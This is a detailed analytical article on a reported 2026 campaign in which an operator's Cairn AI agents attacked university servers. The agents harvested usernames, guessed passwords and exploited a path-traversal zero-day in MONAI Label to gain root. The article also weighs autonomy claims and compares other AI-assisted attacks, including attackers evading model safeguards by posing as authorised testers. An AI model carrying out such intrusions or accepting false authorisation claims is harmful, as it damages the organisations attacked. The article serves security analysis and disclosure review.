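In the other failed run, the agents attacked a university's graphics server and other systems on the same network. They first compiled about 80 usernames from faculty directories, laboratory websites, archived pages and academic papers. Papers often print an author's email address, and the part before the @ sign is often the person's username. A conventional password-guessing program needs somebody to supply such a list, but the agents could make their own by reading the pages.

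According to Bot Mutiny, Amazon calls the usernames real, but some of the 80 people may not have had accounts on the machines under attack. A history professor may have a university email address but no reason to use a graphics server, and archived pages can list people who left years ago.

The agents then spent more than six hours trying more than 30,000 username and password combinations. Reed writes that they targeted "one server", but Zorz lists a remote login service, an administrators' dashboard, network storage, a VPN server and the campus portal. Bot Mutiny also mentions several systems, so Reed's description is probably too narrow.

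This works out to about 80 attempts a minute, or more than one a second. A language model usually takes longer than that to produce a single reply, so it can't have considered each guess separately. An agent presumably wrote or started an ordinary program that went through the list. Hackers have used such programs for decades, so the large number of guesses is no sign of unusual ability in the AI.

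Thirty thousand is also a small number of password guesses. It works out to 375 for each of the 80 usernames, or about 75 per username on each system if the agents spread them evenly over the five systems Zorz lists. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, and trying them all at 80 attempts a minute would take roughly 5,000 years. Guessing over a network works only when somebody has chosen a very common password, or one that a stranger could predict from a name or a department.

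The attempts could have failed even if some of the 80 people had weak passwords. Many systems temporarily block an account after several wrong guesses, and some require a code from the user's phone as well as a password. Either protection could have kept the agents out even when they tried a correct password. The press accounts don't mention whether the university used either one.

### The order of the attempts

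Zorz writes at the start of her article that the agents "spent nearly a full day failing" and then found the zero-day. This may be true, but the published details do not establish it.

The two failed runs add up to about 22 hours. This fits Moses's statement, which KBY Technologies relays from the technology site The Register, that the agents "kept adapting for nearly a full day without human direction". His remark describes how long they worked without instructions, but does not establish that the success came after the failures. The 22 hours could be elapsed time, or the sum of two runs that overlapped. If the operator started both together, both would have ended within about 16 hours, and the agents could have found the MONAI Label flaw while the database run was still going.

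Zorz introduces the password run with "next" and the successful one with "finally". KBY Technologies calls the password run "separate" without placing it before or after the other, and Constantin calls the MONAI Label server "the third target", which may only be its place in her list. None of them gives a starting time for any run. The length of the campaign doesn't settle the order either, because the runs could have come one after the other and still left about 26 of the 48 hours for everything else.

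Parallel runs are quite plausible. The operator who attacked online retailers with Cairn launched 105 projects in six days, about one every 82 minutes. Unless those projects were much shorter than the two failed university projects, several must have run at once.

It is also unclear which university owned which machine. Zorz reports that Amazon's remark about nearly a full day referred to operations against two universities, so the database server probably belonged to one and the graphics server to the other. Constantin does not say who owned the MONAI Label server. The summary of Greig's article describes persistent attacks on two universities and a possible zero-day "in one case", which would mean that one of the same two universities owned the MONAI Label server. But Greig may have counted the university that the operator later entered through a proxy as one of the two.

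These details affect how much the failed attempts could have contributed to the success. If the MONAI Label server was on a network the agents had already explored, they might have learned something useful there. If it belonged to a separate project, they probably started afresh. Bot Mutiny reports that the operator entered "variations of the goal", which suggests several projects, and in that case the agents may not have shared what they found. Either way, the agents succeeded on a different machine, rather than by persisting with either of the failed targets.

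### What persistence was worth

After their direct attacks on Redis failed, the agents changed their approach and used a neighbouring program to look at the internal network. Unlike a simple scanner, which works through its list of checks and stops, they could use a discovery made late in the run to choose new targets.

Moses stressed how long the agents could work, writing that they "ran continuously for 16 hours without breaks, sleep, or working-hour constraints". That is two full working days for a human hacker, and most of the work is tedious. The operator could spend that time asleep or on something else. If a run needs nobody's attention, the operator loses little time when it fails, and one with a long list of addresses can attempt a great many. The cost of running the agents is unknown.

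Still, persistence helps only if there is a way in and the agents are capable of finding it. They mostly switched from one familiar method to another, and both runs relied mainly on guessing passwords. They also seem to have been bad at recognizing when to give up. Cairn's agents check whether they have reached the goal, but they cannot check in the same way whether it is out of reach. An experienced intruder might have left the database after an hour or two and looked for an easier machine.

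KBY Technologies argues that "the number that matters is the 11 minutes, not the 48 hours". That is right for the owner of a vulnerable server, who has very little time to react. But judging how productive the agents were also requires counting the failures, and the two that Amazon described took about 120 times as long as the path from mapping MONAI Label to writing files on its server. Greig calls the MONAI Label attack the only successful attempt, but neither he nor the other journalists report how many addresses the operator supplied or how many runs the agents made, so a success rate can't be calculated from one success and two described failures.

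### Strong defences or weak agents

KBY Technologies describes the two failed targets as "hardened-looking". That overstates the security of the database server, which accepted connections without a password and ran beside a program with a flaw that the agents exploited.

A server can be hard to take over even if its owner exposed it carelessly and never thought much about security. Known techniques stop working once administrators install the updates that block them. If the database's account had few permissions, the agents may have been able to write files, but not anywhere useful. The internal network also shows that some programs on the machine ran in containers. If Redis was one of them, even a successful attack might have given the agents access only to the inside of its container.

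AWS tested a different agent, a penetration-testing product that it sells, and reports that the agent exploited 33 of 37 recently disclosed flaws (89%). Each flaw was in a live practice target, and the agent received an address and a one-line hint and had to reach a hidden marker. If the agents at the universities were nearly as capable, their failure would suggest that the known flaws they tried were not there. But they had no hint and no assurance that the server had any flaw, and they may have been running on a much weaker model.

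The agents may also have used the right technique badly. A small mistake can make an exploit fail, and an agent that misread the server's reply could have steered the others away from a promising approach. An expert could look for such mistakes in the agents' full output.

The contrast with MONAI Label may have more to do with the software than with the defences or the agents' skill. Redis is one of the most widely used databases, and security researchers have examined it for more than a decade. The same agents could plausibly find a simple mistake in a little-used program like MONAI Label but nothing new in Redis. They may also never have looked hard for a new flaw in Redis, since the published list of their attempts consists mostly of standard methods.

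The universities know, or could find out, which versions they were running, what the database's account was allowed to do, and whether any of the 80 people had a weak password. A skilled tester with an exact copy of the database server could check whether the agents missed a way in. Nobody has published such an examination, so the two failures are weak evidence both of good security at the universities and of a general limit on what AI agents can do.

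## What happened in the eleven minutes

The agents never found a working password at any of the universities, but they did not need one on the MONAI Label server because the program accepted requests from anyone who could connect to it. KBY Technologies notes that the agents reached the program's web interface directly.

KBY Technologies also gives the clearest order of events. The agents first identified the web interface's framework, the toolkit its developers had built it with. Programs that share a toolkit tend to arrange their functions in similar ways, so the agents had some idea of what to expect. Next they mapped the interface by working out what the server would do on request. One of its functions accepted uploads. Upload functions are an obvious place to look for vulnerabilities because they save data from strangers to disk. Constantin reports that the agents tested one of the feature's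 fields for path traversal and found it vulnerable. They could then write files of their choosing to the server.

It is unclear whether the agents knew that the program was MONAI Label. If they did, they could have read its public source code, found the mistake there and used the server only to confirm it. The published sequence looks more like a test from outside, done by sending requests and studying the replies. If so, the agents found the mistake without reading the source code, which would have helped them considerably.

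### A name that the program trusted

According to The Hacker News, MONAI Label added the sender's name for a file to the address of its storage folder and saved the file at the resulting address. Developers can easily make this mistake because, in ordinary use, the names come from the viewer on a clinician's computer, which sends sensible ones. But a server cannot distinguish the viewer's requests from those of a stranger's program that imitates it, so it has to check every name. Reed calls the flaw "a basic input-validation failure", meaning that the program acted on outside data without checking it first. KBY Technologies describes a mistake in a single field, which may be all the agents used, but The Hacker News found the same weakness in the handling of both images and labels.

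Because the program required no login, strangers could exploit the flaw. If the university had turned the login on, the flaw would still have been there, but only people with an account could have reached it. The agents would have had to guess passwords again, which had already failed more than 30,000 times on another network. If the program had checked the storage location but still required no login, a stranger could have filled the folder with junk or spoiled the training data, but could not have written anywhere else.

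The attack therefore depended on an unchecked name, a missing login and a server that outsiders could reach. The university could have turned on the login and blocked outside access. But the developers chose to leave the login off by default, and a researcher who installs a program and sees it working may never look at its security settings. Reed asks why the program ships this way. Its developers probably expected it to run on a trusted laboratory network and wanted it to be easy to try.

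### What the clock measures

The period of about 11 minutes runs from when the agents mapped the program to when they could write files on the server. It excludes any time the operator spent collecting addresses and the agents spent finding that this server was worth attacking. It may also exclude the identification of the toolkit, which KBY Technologies places before the mapping. *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software and Took Root* (Faisal, 2026) describes the period in a subheading as "from first look to file write", which probably puts the start a little too early. The accounts don't make clear whether the 11 minutes started when the mapping began or when it ended. Cairn can also run several agents at once, so their combined working time may have been longer than 11 minutes.

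The end point is better defined. After eleven minutes the agents could write files but had not yet run a command on the machine. They later used the same flaw to run their own code and gain root access. Zorz quotes Moses as saying this happened "in a later session", and The Hacker News states that root came "not within those 11 minutes". Neither reports how much later it came. If the session was part of the 48-hour campaign, the gap was less than two days.

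No account mentions a separate step to raise the agents' privileges, so MONAI Label was probably already running as root on that server. If it was, the agents could write almost anywhere on the machine by the end of the 11 minutes, which put them closer to root than they would have been on a carefully configured server. They still had to get a file they had written to run as a program, and an administrator who noticed the file first could have stopped them.

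### How the headlines merged two events

IBTimes UK put "Root Access in 11 Minutes" in its headline, but the summary on the same page correctly has the agents finding the flaw in 11 minutes and gaining root access afterwards. In Faisal's article, the page summary similarly has the agents gaining root access "in minutes", while the subheading correctly ends the 11 minutes at the file write.

Constantin is more careful, but the introduction under her headline puts the 11 minutes and the root takeover in one sentence. Both facts are true, but a hurried reader could think the whole attack took 11 minutes. The summary of *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026), from the Japanese technology site TECH+, is about as short but separates the two events. It reports that the agents found and exploited the flaw in about 11 minutes and took control of the server afterwards.

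The merged version makes the attack sound harder to stop than it was. It implies that the university had 11 minutes to prevent a complete takeover, when it had at least until the later session. It also suggests a speed for the agents, but nobody has published how long they took to get from the first written file to root.

### Whether the flaw was a zero-day

Amazon's "high confidence" that the flaw was a zero-day is based on its search for an earlier fix, issue, advisory or database entry, which found nothing. Such a search can establish that a flaw was undisclosed, but it is harder to determine whether anyone knew of it privately. A well-meaning researcher is unlikely to have found the flaw earlier, because they would normally have told the maintainers, and a fix or notice would usually have followed. The search provides almost no evidence about whether a criminal or an intelligence agency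 had found it, because they would have kept quiet.

Amazon has documented both situations in other software. On 17 October 2026, one of its decoy machines recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell, four days before its public disclosure. AWS notes that the flaw was then under embargo, meaning that the people who knew of it had agreed to keep it secret until a set date. A search of public records that day might have found nothing, like the search for the MONAI Label flaw, although several people already knew of PHP2Shell. In the other case, AWS looked back through its decoys' records and found that a ransomware group called Interlock had exploited a flaw in Cisco's firewall management software for 36 days before Cisco disclosed it.

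There is no sign that anything similar happened with MONAI Label. The maintainers credit the report to AWS's disclosure account, which is consistent with AWS having reported the flaw first, but someone else could have found it earlier and not disclosed it.

Amazon's zero-day label would probably still be accurate even if somebody already knew of the flaw, because the agents used it in September and the maintainers merged their fix only in October. The claim that nobody knew is much stronger, and no search could prove it. Greig is more cautious than Amazon and writes of an "apparent zero-day". His caution is reasonable about who knew of the flaw, but less so about the lack of a fix.

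Amazon also claims that the agents found the flaw on their own. This needs different evidence, because the flaw would still have been a zero-day if an operator had bought a secret exploit and given it to them. But agents that already had an exploit, or whose language model had learned of the flaw in training, would have had little reason to map the program, pick out its upload feature and test it. The order of the steps in Cairn's records is therefore the best public evidence that the agents discovered the flaw themselves.

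CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited flaws, but this may not be independent support for Amazon's account, because CISA may have relied on Amazon. Reed points out that CISA's assessment on the CVE record lists no exploitation, and that the catalog entry does not identify the attacks it is based on.

### A new example of an old mistake

The agents found a new case of path traversal, a type of flaw that hackers have exploited since the early years of the web and that testers learn to check for in their basic training. The zero-day label does not imply a new kind of attack, which would be more worrying because defenders would have no established test or remedy for it.

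In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI for a less routine flaw than the one in MONAI Label. The Next Web describes that flaw as a high-level design mistake, in which a developer had written a faulty assumption into the program. Standard tests tend to miss such mistakes because the program does what its author intended, and the finder has to work out that the intention was wrong. In MONAI Label, the agents only had to try a familiar test in a likely place. A conventional scanner might have found the MONAI Label flaw too, if somebody had run one against a copy of the program.

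The flaw affects version 0.8.5 and earlier, and The Hacker News dates that version to 2024. The faulty code had therefore been public for at least 20 months when the agents found the mistake. Nobody seems to have found it earlier, or at least nobody had published it. KBY Technologies sees the case as a sign that "the time between a flaw existing and someone finding it is shrinking". This flaw is a poor example of that, since it took at least 20 months to find, even though the agents found it within minutes of starting a determined search.

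This suggests that the flaw had gone unnoticed more because few people had examined the program than because finding it required an expert. Few security researchers would have chosen to spend a day on such a specialised tool, but an operator with agents can be less selective. If agents can examine obscure programs with little effort, their flaws may well come to light sooner, though a single case cannot establish how much sooner. KBY Technologies could then turn out to be right in general.

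### What the figure can and cannot measure

Eleven minutes is about 0.4% of a 48-hour campaign. It is how long the one reported success took, and people know the figure only because that attempt succeeded. It would be wrong to conclude that AI agents usually take 11 minutes to find a zero-day, or that another 11 minutes would produce a second one.

An average would have to include the two failed runs, which makes one new flaw in a little over 22 hours. That figure is very rough because it is based on a single discovery. If discoveries came at random and at a steady rate, one success in 22 hours would be consistent (at the usual 95% level) with an average wait of 4 hours to about five weeks. The real uncertainty is larger because the targets differed greatly, the agents may not have been looking for new flaws on the other two, and there may have been more runs that Amazon did not describe.

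Other figures from Amazon measure different things and aren't comparable with this one. AWS tested its own agent only on flaws that were already public. On 3 December 2026, Amazon published an account of an unknown visitor's AI agent attacking one of Amazon's decoys. According to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (2026), also by Faisal, the agent took its 94 actions without a syntax error. It averaged about one action every eight seconds. But the decoy offered fake credentials to anyone who asked, so the agent had no flaw to discover.

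The decoy case helps show how much an agent can do in a short time. At the same pace, the agents at the university could have taken about 80 actions in 11 minutes. A human tester would struggle to send that many separate requests and read each reply in that time, but software would have plenty of time to check one small program methodically. The press accounts do not give the number of actions in the successful run, so it is unknown whether the agents worked at anything like that pace.

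There is a good argument that averages are irrelevant, because an attacker needs only one way in and loses little when agents fail. The operator also has to find a flaw only once. After finding this one, the operator could try it on any other MONAI Label server that lacked a login, so the next victim might have far less than 11 minutes. Amazon believes that a second university was compromised this way.

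Moses also told Greig that such an agent finishes "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert". A security operations center is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, and triage is its first decision about whether an alert is serious. If that decision takes half an hour, the team will be too late to prevent a file write that takes 11 minutes.

Still, one success is rarely enough for an attacker. The agents needed a second to run commands, and a spy or thief would then have had to find something worth taking and get it out. Even a slow response to the first alarm could have interrupted any of these later steps.

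## What the agents decided and what the operator decided

AWS titled its account "Chinese-nexus actor's Cairn AI agents found a zero-day on their own". In a passage Greig quotes, Amazon makes the narrower claim that the agents worked "without the operator choosing each next step". That would still be true if the operator chose some of the steps. Cairn lets a person add hints while the agents work, and none of the press accounts mentions whether this operator added any.

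Other versions of the claim are looser. In its summary, AWS uses the vague phrase "minimal human involvement". Constantin lists the goal and addresses the operator supplied, then writes, "The agents did the rest." That overstates the agents' role, because the operator stepped in during at least one later session.

Moses's remark that the agents kept adapting for nearly a full day without human direction is stronger. But that length of time matches the two failed runs, so the firmest public statement about the agents' independence seems to be about attacks that did not work. KBY Technologies writes only that none of the steps in the successful attack "need a human to have chosen them". This is probably true, but it means only that agents could have chosen the steps alone, and a person may still have helped.

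### Steps, goals and targets

People use "autonomous" for several kinds of freedom. An AI agent can choose the steps of an attack without choosing the goal or the victims, much as a taxi driver chooses the route but not the destination.

In Amazon's account, the agents had a great deal of freedom to choose their steps. They decided to collect usernames from academic papers, switch from the database to a neighbouring program, and test MONAI Label's upload feature. They also chose the order of these steps and when to try something else. A conventional hacking program can do each of these things if somebody has planned for it, but the operator apparently hadn't planned for them.

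The operator presumably started the later session in which the agents gained root access, but no press account gives the prompt. If the operator just repeated the general goal, the agents worked out for themselves how to turn a file write into control of the machine. If the operator had read the earlier results and told the agents to build on them, a person made the decision that led to the takeover. Amazon could show which happened by publishing the prompt.

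The operator set the goal, using several variations of "Obtain shell access." The agents set themselves smaller aims, such as finding a valid username, but these all served that goal. There is no sign that they decided what the access was for or whether to steal anything with it.

The operator also chose the targets by giving the agents a list of addresses, though the agents may have added some. When they guessed passwords for the graphics server, they also tried other systems on the same network. If those systems were not on the list, which Amazon has not published, the agents widened the attack themselves, but only within a university the operator had already picked.

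Much of the operator's work came before the first prompt. The operator had to install Cairn, connect it to a language model, keep a server running and start the runs. This work is easy to overlook in an account of what the agents did over 48 hours. A count of the prompts would better show how much attention the campaign needed. Gambit published one for the attacks on online retailers, but Amazon has not published one for the universities.

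### The second university

In another session the operator was more directly involved, giving the agents a tunnel, or relayed connection, into a second university's network. Zorz reports that the operator also directed them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the operator set up the tunnel from that network's MONAI Label server after using the new flaw to break into it, but The Hacker News notes that Amazon has not confirmed this.

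The tunnel is good evidence that the operator had some kind of access to the network, but it doesn't show how the operator got in. The timing fits Amazon's explanation, because KBY Technologies places this session after the agents had found the flaw. The second university may be able to settle the matter from its own server, but it has not commented publicly.

The public evidence supports one confirmed takeover, of a single server at one university, and one probable intrusion at another. Greig opens by describing the hackers as "breaching several universities", which is more than Amazon has established. The press accounts don't report whether the agents got into any of the machines they attacked through the tunnel, so the second university may have lost control of one server or many.

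Amazon's inference also affects the claim of autonomy. If it is correct, the agents discovered the flaw, but somebody then had to find another university with the same program, use the flaw there and turn the server into a relay. The Cairn records apparently do not show the agents doing this, so the operator probably did it by hand or with other tools. In that case a person used an AI's discovery in a second attack, which is rather different from an AI making the discovery and carrying out the attack.

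If Amazon is wrong and the operator entered the second network by some other route, then the operator could break into a university without the agents' discovery and was a more capable intruder than the one-line goal suggests. On either account, the operator did more than give the agents a goal. This doesn't show that the agents needed the help, because they might have managed the second break-in too. The operator may have found it quicker to do it personally.

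### An instruction that the agents followed

A person asked for access to these machines, and the agents tried to get it. The words "on their own" could also wrongly suggest that the agents themselves decided to hack a university. This is human misuse of AI, and the operator is responsible for it.

Neither Amazon nor the press describes the agents attacking an organisation that the operator had not chosen, or carrying on after an order to stop. Either would make this a different kind of case. The agents found a flaw that the operator may not have expected, but an instruction to obtain access leaves the method open. Even the attempts on neighbouring systems fit the purpose of the instruction.

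The difference matters because the two problems need different remedies. Making agents more obedient to their users would not have protected these universities, since the operator wanted obedient agents. A model that refused to attack them would have helped, but a model often can't tell whether its user has permission. Bot Mutiny summarises a WIRED report on four hacking groups studied by the security company CrowdStrike. The groups used Claude and DeepSeek models, and often got around the safeguards by presenting their attacks as authorised security testing. This claim would be plausible from someone running Cairn, which many people use for such testing. It is not known whether this operator made such a claim, or whether the model had any safeguards to get around.

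### A criminal exploit written with AI

Two other cases from 2026 help show what was unusual about the attack on the universities. In a report of 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had worked together to plan a mass attack using a zero-day. The flaw, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web, let an attacker with a valid login get past the second check, such as a code from the user's phone.

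Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, the program that takes advantage of it. Its evidence comes mainly from the exploit's code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but less direct evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google adds that language models are good at noticing this kind of contradiction in a program's logic, which makes its explanation plausible, but a skilled person can notice one too.

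The criminals set the goal of a mass attack, which would have targeted organisations that used the tool. Google does not say whether the criminals or the model picked the tool. It had the finished exploit but not the conversation that produced it, so it could not tell whether the criminals guided the model closely or made a single request. Amazon's evidence is much better on this point. Google's case shows AI helping to prepare an attack, with no sign of agents carrying one out.

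The attack may never have happened. Google wrote that finding the exploit "may have prevented its use", while the headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says that Google stopped the attack before it started. The article credits Big Sleep, Google's flaw-finding AI agent, with the discovery, but Google does not mention Big Sleep in its account of the case. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the exploit. Google's intervention may therefore be only part of why the exploit did no known damage.

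The two groups of attackers also planned to use their flaws differently. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, explains the criminals' plan by saying that extortionists have to reveal themselves to their victims, so they cannot keep a zero-day secret for long and do best to use it everywhere at once. The operator in Amazon's account apparently used the MONAI Label flaw against only one or two universities. There may have been few other servers worth attacking, or the operator may have wanted to keep the flaw quiet. In either case, the operator decided how widely to use the flaw the agents had found.

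### An agent that chose its own targets

The DeepSeek user whose agent exposed its own files to Unit 42 was a hacker in Zhuhai, China. The hacker had several AI coding tools but mostly gave orders to this one agent through Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent made a long series of decisions, and Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker after the initial task.

The agent began with a published flaw in one program, found 84 installations and failed to break into any of them. It concluded that the program was not used widely enough to be worth more effort. It then compared ten families of software and settled on a program for automating office tasks, partly because the public exploit for it had 258 stars on GitHub. The agent took the stars as a sign that hackers were using the exploit widely. This inference is doubtful, because people also star code they only want to read.

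About 25,000 installations of this program were visible in China. The agent sampled roughly 100 addresses, checked about 40 of them and found three with vulnerable versions. It could not exploit any of the three. One had the kind of form the exploit needed, but required a login first. The agent then scanned more than 50 others, also without success.

This agent had as much freedom over its steps as the agents in Amazon's account, and considerably more over its targets. It chose which program to attack and which installations to try, whereas the operator of Cairn had supplied a list. A person still set the overall aim. The agent did not break into anything. The hacker's confirmed successes came from separate campaigns that Unit 42 describes as manual, in which the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers that used a programming tool called Marimo.

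In these two cases, more freedom therefore did not mean more success, but the cases involved different tools, and possibly different models, so they cannot show how freedom and success are related. Unit 42 writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of manual analysis in minutes. That seems generous for a search that checked a program's version at about 40 addresses, which an ordinary script could also do quickly. Unit 42's point that less carefully configured targets might have been compromised is more convincing, because MONAI Label, which required no login, was such a target.

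The agent's freedom to choose its own steps also harmed its user. The hacker told it to start a file server, and it did so carelessly, which caused the leak. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some of the hacker's requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

### Whether the attack was a first

Constantin quotes Amazon's conclusion that "agentic offensive operations are already happening". Amazon does not claim with this that the university attack was the first, and several such claims would be wrong.

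Four months before the attack, Google had reported a case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, so this was not the first known case. Google wrote only that its case was the first it had identified itself. SiliconANGLE called the Google case the "first confirmed case of its kind", and The Next Web's headline omitted the qualification.

Agents had chosen their own steps in earlier attacks. The hacker in Zhuhai had left an agent to do so in May. Google's report of the same month also describes a suspected Chinese-linked attacker who used agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One of the agents could switch between reconnaissance tools based on its own reasoning. Google does not say whether either attack succeeded. Cairn had also been used in crime before, in the retail attacks that began in July.

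At the university, agents found an unknown flaw during a live attack and used it to take over a real server, apparently with little guidance. None of the earlier cases combined these elements. The criminals in Google's report had a zero-day but no known victim, and the agent in Zhuhai chose its own steps but relied on published flaws and failed. Amazon's report may well be the first detailed public account of such an attack. It is unclear whether the attack itself was the first of its kind, because both Amazon and Unit 42 learned what the agents had done only after somebody left a server open.

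## How the flaw was repaired and made public

Amazon's analysts found the operator's server on 10 September 2026, but users of MONAI Label could not install a repaired version until 22 November, 73 days later. The maintainers took up to 39 of those days to correct the source code and another 34 to release the correction. The dates from the corrected code onwards come from *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (Jack, 2026), an article for Suriq, a company that sells security monitoring.

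| Date | Days since discovery | Event | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | 0 | Amazon finds the operator's server | Nothing, since the flaw was not public |
| 19 October | 39 | Maintainers merge a fix into the source code | Build the program from source, if they knew they should |
| 18 November | 69 | Maintainers publish their advisory | Build from source or cut off access to the server |
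| 20 November | 71 | Amazon publishes its account and the CVE record appears | The same |
| 22 November | 73 | Maintainers release version 0.8.6 | Install 0.8.6 |
| 23 November | 74 | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalog | The same |
| 25 November | 76 | Maintainers release version 0.8.8 | Install 0.8.8 |
| 26 November | 77 | Deadline for US federal civilian agencies | The same |

Bot Mutiny reports that Amazon notified the maintainers, but neither it nor any other account gives the date. Amazon must have done so between 10 September and 19 October, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon or the maintainers were slow. If Amazon notified them within a few days, the maintainers took more than a month to make a fairly small change. But Amazon first had to work out from the agents' output which program they had attacked and confirm that the flaw was real. If that took until October, the maintainers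 may have responded very quickly.

Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The advisory came on day 69, within that limit. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, because secrecy then does little except keep the victims uninformed. The repair of MONAI Label took far longer than seven days, though a company with a full-time security team can meet such a deadline more easily than a small research project can.

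### Why the merged fix protected few users

Merging a fix means adding it to the main copy of a program's source code. According to The Hacker News, with the MONAI Label fix, the server checks that an uploaded file will end up inside an approved folder and rejects some malformed names.

Most users never run that main copy. They install a package, a numbered, ready-to-use version that the maintainers build from the source code when they choose to. The newest package in October was still 0.8.5, from 2024. A researcher who installed MONAI Label the day after the merge would therefore have received the flawed code, and one who already had 0.8.5 would have found no update.

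Users with some technical skill could have built the program from the corrected source, but they had no particular reason to, because the maintainers published no warning for another 30 days.

Attackers were more likely to notice the repair. GitHub shows every change to a public project as a set of lines removed and lines added. A new check on where the server stores uploads shows that earlier versions lacked one, and the lines around it show which part of the program to attack. Hackers have studied repairs this way for decades. Language models make it easier, because an operator can have a model read the changes to thousands of projects and pick out the ones that look like security fixes. Cairn's agents apparently found this flaw without the source code, and would have had even less work to do if they had been able to read the repair.

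There is no public evidence that anyone learned of the flaw from the merged fix. This is only mildly reassuring, because the owners of a research server may not notice an intrusion.

GitHub lets maintainers prepare a security fix in a private copy of the project and then publish the fix, the release and the advisory together. None of the accounts explains why the MONAI Label maintainers merged their fix a month before the advisory, or why the release took 34 days. They hadn't released a new package in almost two years, so they may have had a lot of other code to test. But 0.8.6 came out two days after Amazon's post and 0.8.8 three days after that, which suggests that the work could have gone faster if more people had been paying attention. The maintainers may also have been preparing 0.8.6 for weeks, in which case the timing was a coincidence.

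### Publishing before there was a release

The advisory appeared four days before the first repaired package, and Amazon's account appeared two days before the package. This gave attackers information while most users had no update to install. According to Suriq's Jack, the advisory identifies the vulnerable functions and lists what an attacker could do with them, including running code as the server's own account. People who look for flaws to exploit read new advisories closely, but some users, such as a radiologist whose former student set up the labelling server, probably don't.

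There was also a good case for publishing. At least one attacker had known of the flaw since September, so keeping it secret gave no protection against that attacker. The repair had been visible on GitHub for a month, and anyone who understood it knew about the flaw too. Owners who read the advisory could cut their servers off from outsiders the same day and look for signs of a break-in, without waiting for a new package.

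The maintainers may not have known on 18 November that the release was four days away. In their advisory, they promised the correction only in a future release, and the press reported no date. If the publicity hurried them, waiting for the update could have taken much longer than four days. If they did know the date, there was a strong case for waiting, because four more days of silence after 69 would have done little harm and every user could have had the warning and the update together.

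Publishing was probably the right choice. The month-long delay before the advisory is harder to defend, because during that time attackers could learn of the flaw from the code while the people who ran the servers had not been told.

A year earlier, Project MONAI had faced a similar flaw in its main framework. OSV's *PYSEC 2025 141* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes how a malicious model file could run code on the computer that loaded it. When the entry appeared in September 2025, there were "no known fixed versions". Users could avoid the danger by loading only files they trusted. The MONAI Label flaw was more urgent because a stranger who could reach the server could exploit it without anyone's cooperation.

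### Reports that the flaw was already patched

On 20 November Ferris advised users to install "the release the maintainers shipped on November 18", but no such release existed. The maintainers had published their advisory on 18 November, and Ferris, who relied on a report from the news site BleepingComputer, evidently mistook that for the date of an update. The Hacker News reported on 21 November that there was still no fixed version, and Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* also places the fix in the next release.

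On the same day that The Hacker News published its article, Bot Mutiny wrote that the maintainers had "released a fix". Both were right given what each meant by a fix, since it was public as source code but not as a package. The Hacker News article became outdated a day later, when version 0.8.6 was released.

The mistake about 18 November could have done some harm. An administrator who followed Ferris's advice that weekend would have asked for the newest version and ended up with 0.8.5. Unless they compared that version number with the one in the advisory, they might well have concluded that the server was safe.

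### How outsiders identified the program

AWS's summary of the case refers only to "a zero-day in an open-source application", and the full post describes a medical imaging application that uses AI. Amazon may have left out MONAI Label's name because users could not yet install a fix, but it has not given a reason.

The maintainers of MONAI Label published an advisory two days before Amazon's post, crediting AWS with reporting an upload flaw in the program. Reed infers that this is the flaw Amazon described, and notes that Amazon has not confirmed it. The inference is very safe, because otherwise AWS would have had to report a second flaw of the same kind, in a similar program, at almost the same time. Constantin and The Hacker News state as fact that the program Amazon described was MONAI Label.

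According to Bot Mutiny, Amazon's post mentions that the maintainers published an advisory on GitHub. None of the accounts reports that the post linked to the advisory. It probably didn't, because Reed had both documents and still had to infer that they were connected.

If Amazon left out the program's name to keep attackers from finding it, this achieved very little, because Ferris named MONAI Label on the day the post appeared. The omission may have done more to slow down the owners of affected servers, who had to learn from the press or GitHub that the story concerned them.

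### The CVE record and the score of 9.8

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, supplied the record of 20 November. Many scanning tools and inventories look up flaws by CVE number, so for the two days after the advisory their users had to recognise the flaw by name. The advisory page still showed no CVE number on 21 November. The Hacker News attributes this to a delay in updating the page and rules out a second flaw.

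According to the record, attackers had exploited the flaw since September. This adds no independent evidence about the attack, because Intruder's references for the record are the fix, the advisory, the catalogue's own page in the US National Vulnerability Database and an article in The Register about Amazon's account.

The record also carries a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It comes from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which assigns a fixed number to each of several ratings and combines them with a formula. Four of the ratings describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

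- The attack works over a network (0.85).
- It does not depend on unusual conditions (0.77).
- The attacker needs no account (0.85).
- No legitimate user has to do anything, such as open a file (0.85).

The formula multiplies these together, and then by a constant:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Three more ratings describe the damage to confidentiality (an attacker reads data), integrity (an attacker changes it) and availability (the system stops working). The record rates all three as high, which is worth 0.56 each:

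Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The formula multiplies what is left after each loss, so a second or third kind of damage adds less than the first. The value inside the square brackets would be 0.56 with one high rating, 0.81 with two and 0.915 with three.

The eighth rating, scope, concerns whether the damage crosses into a system under separate security control. The record rates it as unchanged, and in that case the score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

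Base score = 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

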